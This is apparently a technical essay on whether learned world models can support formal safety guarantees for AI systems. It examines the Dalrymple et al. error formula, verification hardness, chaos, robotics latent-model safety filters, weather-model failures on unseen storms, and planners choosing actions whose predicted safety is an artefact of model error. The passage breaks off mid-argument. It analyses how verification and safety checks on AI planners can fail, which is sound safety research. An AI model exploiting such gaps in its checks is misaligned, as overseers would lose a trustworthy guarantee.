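Dalrymple and colleagues give this formula in a footnote as a simple example of how a guarantee can allow for a world model that may be wrong. If the probability of staying safe under the model is p instead of 1, the guarantee falls to p − 1 + (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the formula gives a guarantee of only 37%. A million steps take less than 12 days at one action per second, and a 99% guarantee over that many steps requires ε to be about 10⁻⁸.

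Testing alone can hardly establish an ε this small. If the model fails with probability ε in each independent test, the probability of no failures in N tests is about exp(−ε × N). This drops to 5% when N is 3/ε, so ruling out an error rate of 10⁻⁸ with 95% confidence takes about 300 million tests without a failure.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a milder example, in which a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, and they conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. A car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of passing the test, and it would take about three million miles without an intervention to reach 95% confidence. They add that the conclusion may fail if people get used to self-driving cars and drive more aggressively around them.

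The formula also requires that the probability of an error at each of the n steps be at most ε, whatever has happened before. Suppose a component is certain to fail once in 1,000 steps and is equally likely to fail at any of them. Before the first step, its probability of failing at any particular step is 0.001. The formula would give a 37% chance of surviving all 1,000 steps, but the true chance is zero, because the risk rises with each step the component survives and reaches 1 at the last step.

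Lobel and Parr require the bound to hold at every state and for every policy, but a tester can sample only the states that some policy reaches. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a second version of the lemma for an error averaged over recorded data. This version adds a term for how much the policy being evaluated differs from the one that collected the data, so three hundred million tests under one policy do not establish ε for another.

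The formula also works poorly for models that are slightly wrong about quantities. If a model puts the water level at exactly 2.10 and the true level is 2.11, the two distributions do not overlap, so ε is 1 and the guarantee is zero after a single step. Gronwall's bound handles such errors better because it depends on their size. In other cases the formula is too cautious, because it counts every model error as a safety failure even though many are harmless.

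### Longer horizons make proofs harder

A longer horizon also makes it harder to prove that the model itself is safe. No verifier can avoid this in every case, because the problem studied in *Iterated Narrow Networks* goes from NP-complete through NEXP-complete to undecidable as the time limit is relaxed. To prove this, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm construct a ReLU network with four inputs, four outputs and at most four units per layer that can carry out any computer program when applied repeatedly to its own output.

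The network stores the program's memory in the digits of a number, written in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3. Multiplying the number by 4 brings the next digit to the front, where the network can read it. One of the four coordinates stays at zero while the digits read are valid and becomes positive if any is invalid, so a meaningless starting state cannot be mistaken for a program.

Deciding whether a path ever reaches a certain region can be equivalent to deciding whether a program ever finishes, which no algorithm can do in general. A time limit on the path corresponds to a time limit on the program.

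The version for neural ODEs needs a fifth state variable, because converting the network to a slightly different type of unit adds one. It applies to the states that a solver computes in steps of length 1, for a vector field that changes with time. It is still unknown whether the exact continuous path of such an equation can also imitate any program.

For smooth networks at most six units wide, the verification problem with time limit T remains NP-complete even if the verifier may give either answer in borderline cases. This result assumes that the verifier's running time is measured as a function of T.

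The construction relies on each shift multiplying a coordinate by 4, so an error made at one step is about 4ᵏ times as large k steps later, the same exponential growth as in Gronwall's bound. Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that networks that never increase distances avoid the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases. If they are right, contraction both limits the trajectory error and makes long-horizon proofs easier.

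### Long-run statistics of chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, nearby paths separate exponentially even though they stay within a bounded region. In the Lorenz system, a small difference grows by a factor of about 2.5 per time unit, so an error of one millionth grows to about 1 in roughly 15 time units. Systems such as the weather have no controller to stop this growth.

Some questions about chaotic systems can be answered without predicting the exact path. Someone designing a flood barrier needs to know how often the water will exceed a given height, not on which days. For many chaotic systems, the fraction of time spent in each part of the state space is the same for almost every starting state. A model could therefore predict these long-run statistics well even if its individual paths are wrong.

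A model that predicts accurately over short times can still get a system's long-run statistics wrong. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained neural ODEs on 10,000 points from the Lorenz system. One model had an average relative error below 5% on 8,000 test points, but its long paths looked unlike almost all paths of the true system.

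They then trained similar networks to match the slopes of the one-step map as well as its values. The slopes describe how a small change in the current state alters the next one. The table compares long-run results for three network designs. The distribution error is the average distance by which one would have to move the model's probability to obtain the true distribution. The growth-rate error concerns the Lyapunov exponents, which are the average rates at which small differences grow or shrink:

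| Network design | Distribution error, values only | Distribution error, values and slopes | Growth-rate error, values only | Growth-rate error, values and slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 18.97 | 0.68 | 9.70 | 0.012 |
| Residual | 1.36 | 0.14 | 10.85 | 0.011 |
| Fourier | 10.54 | 1.31 | 22.16 | 0.051 |

Park and colleagues explain the improvement with a result called *shadowing*. It applies to uniformly hyperbolic systems, which are idealised chaotic systems in which every direction steadily expands or contracts. If the model's values and slopes are accurate at every step, each of its paths stays close to some path of the true system. The model's path therefore resembles something the true system could do. But that true path starts from a slightly different state, so shadowing does not help predict what will happen from the state the engineer observed.

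Even so, the true path that the model follows may be one that almost no starting state would produce, in which case its statistics are misleading. Park and colleagues assume in their theorem that this does not happen. They also tested a one-variable system in which it does, and the network got the long-run statistics wrong even though it had learned both values and slopes accurately.

The method also worked on systems the theorem does not cover, since most of the test systems were not uniformly hyperbolic. On an equation with 127 variables after discretisation, the best model trained on slopes matched more than half of the first 64 growth rates to within 10%, while the best ordinary model matched two. But slopes are harder to obtain than values. With 127 variables there are 16,129 slopes at every state, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that estimating them can take a lot of computation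 for large systems.

Safety questions often concern rare events, for which even a small distribution error can be too large. The Lorenz system's paths span roughly 40 units, so a model could place the system 40 units from its true position 1% of the time and add only 0.4 to the distribution error, less than the 0.68 in the table. If the unsafe states make up that 1%, the model's statistics give no useful information about them.

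### The dispute over structural model error

Forecasters usually deal with chaos by running simulations from many starting states and reporting probabilities. This accounts for uncertainty about the starting state, but it relies on having the right equations. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that even slightly wrong equations can make the probabilities misleading. The paper calls a difference between the model's dynamics and the true dynamics *structural model error*.

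Frigg and colleagues use an imaginary fish pond to show how a small model error grows. The variable r is the population as a fraction of the pond's capacity, and the model predicts next week's value as 4r(1 − r). The true rule's prediction for the next week never differs from the model's by more than 0.005. They started 1,024 simulated populations close to the true value and ran them under both rules. After two and four weeks, the two sets of forecasts overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they were almost completely separate, so the model gave high probabilities to population sizes that did not occur and low probabilities to those that did.

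The timing fits the growth of errors described above. Under the model's rule, a small difference roughly doubles each week on average, so weekly errors of 0.005 add up to about 0.08 after four weeks and to more than 1 after eight. Since r ranges from 0 to 1, the error after eight weeks would be larger than the full range of r.

Small errors in a model's equations can make its forecasts useless. Frigg and colleagues call this the *hawkmoth effect*, by analogy with the butterfly effect. They claim that it threatens nonlinear models in general, and that anyone who uses one for prediction has to show that the model is exempt. They base this partly on mathematical results about structural stability. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations preserves the overall pattern of its paths, and many nonlinear systems are not structurally stable.

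Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that small structural differences between models sometimes matter greatly. A week or more before Hurricane Sandy reached land in 2012, one leading weather model predicted that it would hit New York, and another predicted that it would head out to sea. But climate modellers report that most small changes to their models do not change the results much.

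Nabergall and colleagues also argue that a lack of structural stability is not a structural version of the butterfly effect. In a strongly chaotic system, almost all nearby starting states lead to paths that separate quickly. A similar claim about equations would require a definition of "almost all" nearby equations, and they see no natural one. They conclude that modellers have to judge each case on the evidence.

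Frigg and Smith (2022) reject these criticisms in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*. They maintain that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how useful its probability forecasts can be.

Nabergall and colleagues defend using climate models without a proof of stability, which is reasonable when the alternative is no forecast at all. Someone who offers a safety guarantee is making a stronger claim. Even by Nabergall and colleagues' standard, they would need evidence that the particular system does not magnify small errors in its equations, regardless of who is right about nonlinear models in general.

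Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that chaos makes an adequate world model impossible. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. In the fish pond, however, a model that allowed for every rule within 0.005 of the original could rule out almost no population sizes after eight weeks, so its guarantee would be correct but of little use.

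They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. The feedback example counts against this. The controller with u = u\* − 4(x − x\*) stays within 0.005 of its plan, although its model could not predict the uncorrected path even five time units ahead. An AI system that keeps correcting its course could also reach its goal without an accurate long-range model. Nothing would correct its side effects on variables it does not steer. For example, a trading system can make a profit every day even if no one can predict how its trades will affect the wider economy over a year.

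## Safety guarantees for learned latent world models

Unlike the engineer in the earlier examples, a robot that works from camera images cannot measure the state directly. Roboticists therefore train a neural network to extract a state from the images, then apply the methods for low-dimensional systems to this learned state. Their work is the closest existing link between verified neural ODEs and large world models.

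### From images to a safety check

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) built such a system and tested it on several tasks, including moving a simulated two-jointed arm to a goal position. An encoder compresses each camera image into five numbers. To capture velocity, the system appends the change in each number since the previous image, which gives a latent state of ten numbers. The latent dynamics model, a neural network, predicts the next latent state from the current one and the two motor commands. Another network uses the five numbers to compute a *safety score*, which should be positive for acceptable positions and negative for forbidden ones. A planner searches for motor commands whose predicted latent states approach the goal and keep a high enough score.

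Neural ODE verifiers already deal with learned dynamics. The encoder and the learned score are new, and both can make a correct proof misleading.

The encoder may discard information that matters for safety. If it maps a safe situation and an unsafe one to the same latent state, no score computed from that state can tell them apart. Training on prediction alone does not prevent this, because it rewards latent states that are easy to predict. In the extreme case, the encoder maps every image to zero and the dynamics model always predicts zero, so the model error is zero even though the latent state contains no information. Nath and colleagues prevent this collapse with a training term that spreads the latent states out in a bell-shaped distribution. The encoder can still drop a single detail, such as a thin cable in front of the arm.

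The specification is also learned. Latent numbers have no physical meaning, so an engineer cannot use them to write a limit on an angle. Nath and colleagues instead train the score on labelled images. If the score is positive for a forbidden position, a verifier can correctly prove that the arm stays where the score is positive, but the arm may still do what the specification was meant to forbid. The labels can be imperfect too. In one task, two robot arms carry a rope over an obstacle, and the rule that labels the images relies on an estimate of how far the rope sags.

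Finally, the model error is a distance between latent states. Doubling every latent value, and adjusting the other networks to match, doubles the error without changing anything about the robot, so an error of 0.1 could correspond to a millimetre or a metre. The "true" latent state is also the encoder's output for the next image, so the measured error excludes any information the encoder discards.

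### Planning around a calibrated error set

Nath and colleagues bound the latent error with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses errors on held-out data to bound errors on new data. With 999 held-out transitions, for example, a new error exceeds the 990th smallest held-out error with a probability of at most 1%, provided that the new transition is *exchangeable* with the held-out ones. This is true if all of them are random draws from the same source. The number of transitions needed doesn't depend on the dimension, unlike the number for a worst-case bound. Nath and colleagues weight each direction by the typical size of errors in it, so the error set is an ellipsoid.

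For a plan of T steps with a total failure probability δ, the method allows a failure probability of δ/T at each step. The planner surrounds the planned path with a tube of the states the system could reach if every step added some error from the ellipsoid while a feedback controller steered back towards the plan. It tries to keep the whole tube above the safety threshold and inside a region that contains about 90% of the calibration states. The robot then carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again.

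Their theorem guarantees that the latent states and controls stay inside their tubes for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes that the error at every step is exchangeable with the calibration errors, and that the ellipsoids used in planning contain those at the states the robot actually visits. It also assumes that the controller works for a linear approximation of the latent dynamics around the plan, so the guarantee does not account for the error of that approximation.

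The theorem is about latent states, so extending it to the robot also requires the safety score to be correct. Nath and colleagues calibrate the score's threshold on held-out images of violations, so that a new violation drawn the same way falls below the threshold with a chosen probability. But the planner searches for states with high scores instead of drawing them at random, and these include any forbidden states that the score wrongly rates as safe.

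Nath and colleagues use a horizon of 5 steps for the two-jointed arm and 10 for the other two tasks with safety constraints, moving a cube and moving the rope. At the rates at which they recorded the data, these horizons last 0.1 and 0.5 seconds. They set the failure probability to 0.1 for the arm and the cube and 0.4 for the rope. If 0.4 applies to the whole plan, as in the theorem, the rope's latent state stays in its tube for half a second with a probability of at least 60%. A typical recorded rope movement lasts about 80 steps, or eight horizons. Adding the failure probabilities for all eight gives more than 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound for a whole movement. Covering all 80 steps with a total failure probability of 0.1 would take only about 800 calibration transitions, and Nath and colleagues had tens of thousands. But the tubes would be wider and would leave the planner less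 room.

Planning with tubes clearly helped in simulation. The table gives the share of about 35 runs per task that never violated the constraint:

| Planner | Two-jointed arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tubes | 100% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Same constraints, no tubes | 100% | 30.6% | 69.4% |
| Earlier latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37.1% |
| No safety constraints | 0% | 0% | 54.3% |

With 95% confidence, 35 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 8%. Nath and colleagues tested the planner on real robot arms without tubes or safety constraints. They also left their hardest task, pushing a T-shaped block, out of the safety tests. That task needs a 144-dimensional latent state and involves repeated contact, and even the unconstrained planner succeeded in only about 52% of runs.

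### Checking every state the sensors allow

A planner that starts from a single latent state treats the robot's current state as known exactly. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, drop this assumption for a simulated quadrotor that carries a load on a 0.8-metre rod through a gate 1.2 metres square. Their encoder compresses the 16 state variables, instead of images, into 8 numbers. Three safety scores, each a weighted sum of the 8 numbers plus a constant, represent vertical clearance, sideways clearance and the energy of the load's swing.

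The method allows for a measurement error of up to 0.05 in each position and velocity and 0.02 in each angle and rate of rotation, so the possible states form a 16-dimensional box. The software passes this box through the encoder layer by layer, enlarging it where necessary so that the result contains the encoding of every state in the box. Each score is a weighted sum, so the software can compute its exact minimum over this set. The controller then keeps the acceleration as close to the planned one as it can without letting the worst-case scores fall too quickly.

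Wu and colleagues checked 3,324 individual scores over five test flights. Checking the whole set of possible states gave "safe" for 44.4% of the scores, and checking only the central estimate gave "safe" for 48.5%. In the 135 checks that make up the difference, the central estimate looked safe but some other possible state did not. The controller that used the set got through the gate in all five scenarios, compared with one for the controller that used only the central estimate and two for a version with a fixed safety margin. Each scenario is a single flight, so the results show that the method can help but not how often.

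Wu and colleagues prove that, at a given moment, every state in the box scores at least the computed minimum. Extending this to the quadrotor's motion requires a bound on the error of the latent dynamics. Their controller uses the 99.5% quantile of the observed errors, which 0.5% of them exceed, and they acknowledge that it isn't a worst-case bound. The controller runs 50 times a second, so if flights resemble the data, the error in each score exceeds this quantile about once every four seconds.

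They also measured the latent error over 547 steps near the gate, and the largest was 2.46. The guarantee transfers to the physical system only if the allowance for each score is at least as large as the effect of this error on that score. The allowance minus the effect was −2.33, −1.48 and −0.67, so the guarantee does not transfer for any of the three scores. The effect is 7 to 10 times the allowance, partly because the calculation assumes that the error points in the worst direction. Like the steepest observed slope, 2.46 is the maximum of a sample, and the true worst case could be larger.

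If the differences were not negative, the proof would cover one control step at a time. The quadrotor would stay safe as long as the controller could find a suitable acceleration at every step and the error bound remained valid.

Wu and colleagues trained the encoder to preserve six quantities that they had written as formulas, including both clearances. This made the encoder less likely to discard safety-relevant information. The approach works for hazards that people can already describe in terms of a known state. Such formulas are not available when a system's only input is images, or for hazards nobody has thought of.

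### Correcting the safety estimate during operation

Both methods measure the model's errors before the robot starts work, so a later change in the environment can invalidate the calibration. The method in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) keeps measuring the error while the robot runs.

The method starts with a learned *safety value*, which estimates, for each latent state, the lowest safety score the robot would encounter from then on if it acted as safely as possible. The value is learned through practice inside the world model, so if the model is too optimistic, the value will be too. A filter lets the robot's usual policy act if the value of the predicted next state is high enough, and otherwise substitutes the safest known action.

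At each step, Cao and Bansal compare the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new image. They use the recent errors to set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, search the ball for the state with the lowest safety value, and give that value to the filter. The method tends to enlarge the next ball when an error exceeds the radius, and shrinks it when errors stay inside. A cap computed from calibration runs limits the radius.

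In one simulation, a car enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. An existing method measures how much the predictions of several networks differ, but the predictions stayed similar inside the zone, and the car hit an obstacle. The measured prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time.

Their theorem bounds how often the latent error exceeds the radius. With the settings for a simulated robot arm, the probability is at least 95% that, over T steps, this happens in at most a fraction

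0.3 + 17/T

of them. For 100 steps, or ten seconds, the bound is 47%. With the settings for their real robot arm, the confidence falls to 75%, and the bound for ten seconds is about 56%. The theorem assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter starts to intervene. It covers the whole run on average, so the errors could all occur in the moments before a collision. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

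The experimental evidence is stronger than the theorem. In 480 runs on the real arm, the researchers replayed recorded successes and failures under each method. The arm's task was to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. When the model received delayed images, the best competing method prevented half as many failures as theirs. In simulation, a method that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe had fewer failures under changed conditions, but it often left the arm unable to finish its task.

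The correction helps only if an error shows up before any harm does, as it did on the slippery road. The encoder infers the current state from both the image and the model's prediction, which could pull the inferred state towards the prediction and hide part of the error.

### Error bounds for compressed physical models

Engineers were compressing large states into small ones long before the current work on world models. In the position paper *Reduced-Order Models*, Ghosh (2026) argues that the engineers' models already had the parts of a world model, as well as error bounds, which learned models lack.

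A data centre, for example, may have about a hundred temperature sensors. If most of the variation comes from ten or fewer patterns, such as warm air collecting behind one row of servers, a weighted sum of those patterns describes the whole temperature field. The weights are the latent state. The encoder computes them from the readings, and a decoder adds up the weighted patterns. The model then predicts how the weights change when an operator adjusts the air conditioning.

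One can check what the encoder has lost by using the decoder to add up the patterns and comparing the result with the original readings. Ghosh notes that Turk and Pentland's 1991 face-recognition system used this difference to reject images that were not faces. Nath and colleagues train their encoder without a decoder, so their system has no such check. Ghosh also describes a 2026 theorem that encoders trained similarly to theirs recover the true state variables, up to a linear transformation. But the theorem requires variables that follow a bell-shaped distribution and change by a fixed rule with added noise, which is unlikely to fit an arm that collides with things.

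For some equations, engineers can bound the error of a compressed solution without calibration data. They substitute the solution into the full equations and measure the *residual*, the amount by which the equations fail to hold. If the full equation is 2x = 10 and the compressed model gives x = 4.9, the residual is 0.2, and dividing it by 2 gives the error, 0.1. In larger problems, dividing the size of the residual by a known constant gives an upper bound on the error. *Reduced Basis Methods* (2015) confirms that such bounds are rigorous and quick to compute for a class of linear problems. A residual bound applies to each individual prediction, whereas a conformal bound holds on average over predictions like those in the calibration data. But, as with neural abstractions, the residual bound limits only the error relative to the equations, not relative to the physical room.

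The bounds become less useful when the system changes over time. Engineers have to accumulate the residuals from step to step, much as Gronwall's bound accumulates model error, and *Reduced Basis Methods* reports that the resulting estimates perform badly over long times. An early method described in *Error Estimation for Reduced-Order Models* linearizes the equations around the starting time, so its estimates hold for only a few time steps. According to *A Tree-Based Localized Reduced Basis Method for Parametrized Parabolic PDEs* (2026), existing estimators for equations such as the heat equation rigorously bound the error at individual moments but leave out the error in the rate of change.

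Linear compression also limits which systems the models can describe. A warm front that moves across a room looks different at every position, so a sum of a few fixed patterns cannot reproduce it. Ghosh regards overcoming this limit as the main advantage of neural encoders, which can represent a moving front by its position.

Ghosh's central example is a data-centre model. According to Ghosh, its error over tens of seconds was bounded in advance at a few percent for conditions inside the range of its training data and about ten percent outside it. The position paper has only placeholders where the references for these figures should be. The published errors of similar models come from comparisons with measurements. Ghosh and Joshi (2014), in *Proper Orthogonal Decomposition-Based Modeling Framework for Improving Spatial Resolution*, predicted air temperatures at places without sensors and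 found a maximum error of 3.2%. Samadiani, Joshi and colleagues, in *Reduced order thermal modeling of data centers via distributed sensor data*, found an average error of 0.68 °C but local errors of up to about 8 °C, large enough to matter to a server there. These results measure the models' accuracy in the tests but do not bound the error of the next prediction. The bounds for known linear equations support Ghosh's argument better.

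Ghosh also writes that no accepted method gives a neural dynamics model the kind of advance certificate classical linear models had. The closeness proofs of Mathiesen and colleagues come near to one for small networks, but they too need the system's equations, so Ghosh is right about learned models of systems whose equations are unknown. One remedy proposed in the position paper is to have a verified reduced-order model approve or veto actions suggested by a learned model. The veto would cover only the hazards included in the reduced-order model.

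### Models designed for verification

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a research agenda, not a working system, in which an agent learns a world model that a verifier can analyse. The verifier runs throughout learning, and Delgrange argues against training a model first and verifying it afterwards. Delgrange cites Dalrymple and colleagues' work as a related agenda.

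The proposal relies on earlier results, some of them Delgrange's, showing that researchers can measure a learned model's *abstraction error*, the difference in behaviour between the compressed model and the environment. A standard definition treats two states as close if they give similar rewards and lead to similar next states with similar probabilities. Including rewards, which have a meaning outside the latent space, addresses a weakness of the latent prediction error. An encoder that maps every image to zero has a latent prediction error of zero, but if collisions reduce the agent's reward, the encoder discards the information needed to predict that reward, so its abstraction error is large.

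The reward has to express the specification. Delgrange recommends deriving the reward from a logical formula, such as "eventually deliver the package and never collide", instead of tuning it by hand. Agents generally cannot feasibly learn from samples to satisfy formulas in the usual logic for such statements, so Delgrange favours discounted logics, in which later events count for less. These come with learning guarantees, but they weaken the safety requirement. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision 500 steps away has less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. The agent also needs a way to detect collisions from its observations, so part of the specification may still be learned.

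Existing estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has explored every state. Delgrange illustrates the problem with a delivery robot in a warehouse. After training mostly in the main corridor, the robot finds a shortcut that the model predicts to be safe, but the data include no forklifts there. Delgrange wants the error estimates to change as the agent learns, so that the verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot had enough data about it.

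A related method, *safe policy improvement*, keeps every world model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it improves on the old one under all of them. This is the same logic as family safety, with the data determining the family. The method works for small environments with finitely many states, but it needs a lot of data even there. A recent extension to deep networks provides theorems, but Delgrange notes that it has no practical algorithm that uses the world model to choose actions.

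For unfamiliar situations, Delgrange proposes that a language model write the world model as a short program in a formal modelling language. A verification tool would check the program against the specification, and the language model would revise the program using any counterexamples. People can read such a program, and its variables can stand for ordinary things such as the positions of corridors and forklifts, so this approach avoids both the learned score and the latent units. However, if the program leaves out the forklifts, the robot can still hit one despite a valid proof that it will not collide.

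## Whether accurate average prediction can replace a worst-case bound

Worst-case error bounds for learned models are often too loose to use or depend on premises that data can't confirm. Yet large learned models make accurate predictions for systems with millions of variables, which suggests that worst-case theory may be too pessimistic and that a safety argument could rely on measured accuracy instead.

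### Weather forecasts

The best evidence for this view comes from weather forecasting. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson et al., 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model that predicts global weather in six-hour steps. It tracks 84 variables at each of about a million grid points, so each state has some 87 million numbers. A grid over all of those numbers, with ten measurements per axis, would need about 10^(87 million) measurements, while four snapshots a day for 45 years provide about 66,000.

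The forecasts are nevertheless better than those of the leading physics-based system, an *ensemble* (a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes) run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. WeatherNext Cyclones beat it on 99.2% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time that Alet and colleagues tested. Five days ahead, its average error in a cyclone's position was 230 km, against 370 km for the European ensemble. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, September 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's hurricane model had been more accurate that year than the US National Hurricane Center's own track forecasts. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reported that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models first forecast a track toward Louisiana, while the DeepMind model correctly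 forecast one toward the western Florida Panhandle.

These results are consistent with the sample counts given earlier because forecast scores are averages over states that the atmosphere actually visits, whereas the sample counts concern the worst state in a region. Safety depends on how such a model behaves in the rare states that barely affect its score.

### Removing the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this question in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by deleting strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, a learned weather model. The deleted storms served as gray swans, which are events that are physically possible but missing from the historical record.

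The full training set covers 1979 to 2015. Lower air pressure at the centre means a stronger cyclone, so they made a second set by deleting every snapshot with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, along with the snapshots just before it. This removed a quarter of the data and nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. A control set of the same size kept the strong storms and omitted other snapshots at random. Two more sets omitted strong storms only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. On each of the five sets, they trained five networks from different random starting weights, then tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

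Each version produced 255 forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from the full and control versions had the pressure falling below 970 hectopascals, the threshold used for Category 5. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and then staying above 980 hectopascals for five days. Results for all 20 storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in its training data, the version trained without strong storms predicted weakening.

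Standard scores did not reveal the failure, since all three versions had similar accuracy for global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong cyclones. This is unsurprising because cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If errors there were otherwise typical, doubling the squared error at those points would raise the global average by about 0.5%. Average error similarly obscured the failures of the Koopman network discussed earlier, which occurred near a corner of the region.

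A verifier could have correctly proved that Hurricane Lee's central pressure stays above 980 hectopascals for five days in the model version trained without strong storms, even though the real storm reached Category 5.

The versions trained on strong storms from another ocean did better. They predicted that every test storm would intensify, and many of their forecast pressures were well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones performed about as well as the full version. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help, although their pressures are just as low, because different physical processes drive them.

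The same group found a similar effect in an actual disaster. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied the Dubai storm of April 2024, when 12-hour rainfall around the city reached 60 mm. The training data there peaked at 33 mm, yet two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, probably because the data contained similar storms with as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. Sun and colleagues found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. They lacked the resources to retrain the models without the similar storms, so this explanation has less support than the cyclone result.

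A model that can transfer experience between places is more useful than one that memorises each place. But anyone who relies on that transfer has to know that the data contain a comparable event and that the same mechanism produces it in both places. Meteorologists can judge this for storms. It is much harder to judge which past economic events share a mechanism with a crisis that has never happened.

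### Replies from newer forecasting models

Sun and colleagues expected their cyclone result to apply to other learned weather models, but they tested only one, chosen partly because it took little compute to train. Newer models have since improved considerably on extreme events, and Alet and colleagues say their results challenge the conventional view that machine learning performs poorly on them.

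Part of the debate is about how to score the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues reported that three learned models underestimated how often temperature and wind records are broken, and by how much. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond the record* that those models predict an average of the possible futures. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to reach 36 or 42 degrees, and the record is 40. The average is 39, so the forecast shows no record even if the model has learned that there is a 50% chance of breaking the record.

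Ensembles avoid this problem. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared ensembles on heat records over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. For two learned ensembles, the ranges were 9–17% and 11–21%. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that learned ensembles kept their advantage even for heat and cold far beyond local records, although their advantage for wind shrank as the records became more extreme.

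These studies show that learned models do not always fail on record-breaking weather. But a local record may be ordinary weather somewhere else, and Sun and colleagues withheld a whole class of events from training, which none of these studies did. WeatherNext Cyclones also learned from a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms, the kind of examples that the cyclone experiment removed.

A model with a good overall score can still get some properties of a storm wrong. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, another Google DeepMind model, located about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than the European ensemble did but tended to underestimate their peak winds. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the learned model Pangu-Weather was better on cyclone tracks overall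 but worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly. An overall score therefore wouldn't show whether a model meets a specification about wind speed or sudden turns.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

A model can also predict accurately without representing the rule that produces the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

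Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further on a small set of examples of the gravitational force on each planet. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need few examples, because the force follows from the masses and the distance. Its predictions were inaccurate. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions in five different samples. They found a different formula for each sample, and none was Newton's. In three of the five, the force did not depend on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

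Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness. About 90% of their top-ranked moves were legal. But when Vafa and colleagues trained one of them to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves. Predicting moves had not required it to track the full board.

Two models may predict equally well until someone intervenes. For example, after a rocket pushes an asteroid, a model that fits an ellipse to all the asteroid's past positions will tend to continue the old orbit, while a model that calculates the force from the current state can follow the new one.

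The failure may be due to the network's design rather than to learning from predictions. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and that the network initially treats neighbouring bins as unrelated. The trained network's internal map of positions was too distorted to calculate distances reliably. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training and gave the network only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces. With a long history of positions, it fitted ellipses instead.

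The result from Liu and colleagues makes it more plausible that learned world models can capture real mechanisms. But they knew the law they were looking for and chose settings that suited it. Where nobody knows the law, the assumption that the next state depends only on the recent past also needs justification.

### Choosing the action that looks best

A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, so the accuracy of past forecasts is a fair guide to the accuracy of future ones as long as conditions stay similar. But an AI system that plans with a world model chooses which predictions to act on. It prefers actions with good predicted outcomes, including some that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

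Suppose a tank's pump has four settings, and the specification requires the water to stay at least 11 cm below the rim. The true margin is 10 cm at every setting, so none is acceptable. The model's estimate of each margin is independently 2 cm too high or 2 cm too low with equal probability, so its errors average zero.

If an engineer picks a setting without consulting the model, the estimated margin is 12 cm or 8 cm, and a verifier that trusts the model accepts it half the time. A planner instead picks the setting with the largest estimate. That estimate is 12 cm unless all four errors are negative, which has a probability of 1/16. The average estimate for the chosen setting is

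(15/16) × 12 + (1/16) × 8 = 11.75 cm,

and the verifier accepts an unsafe setting 94% of the time. More choices make it worse:

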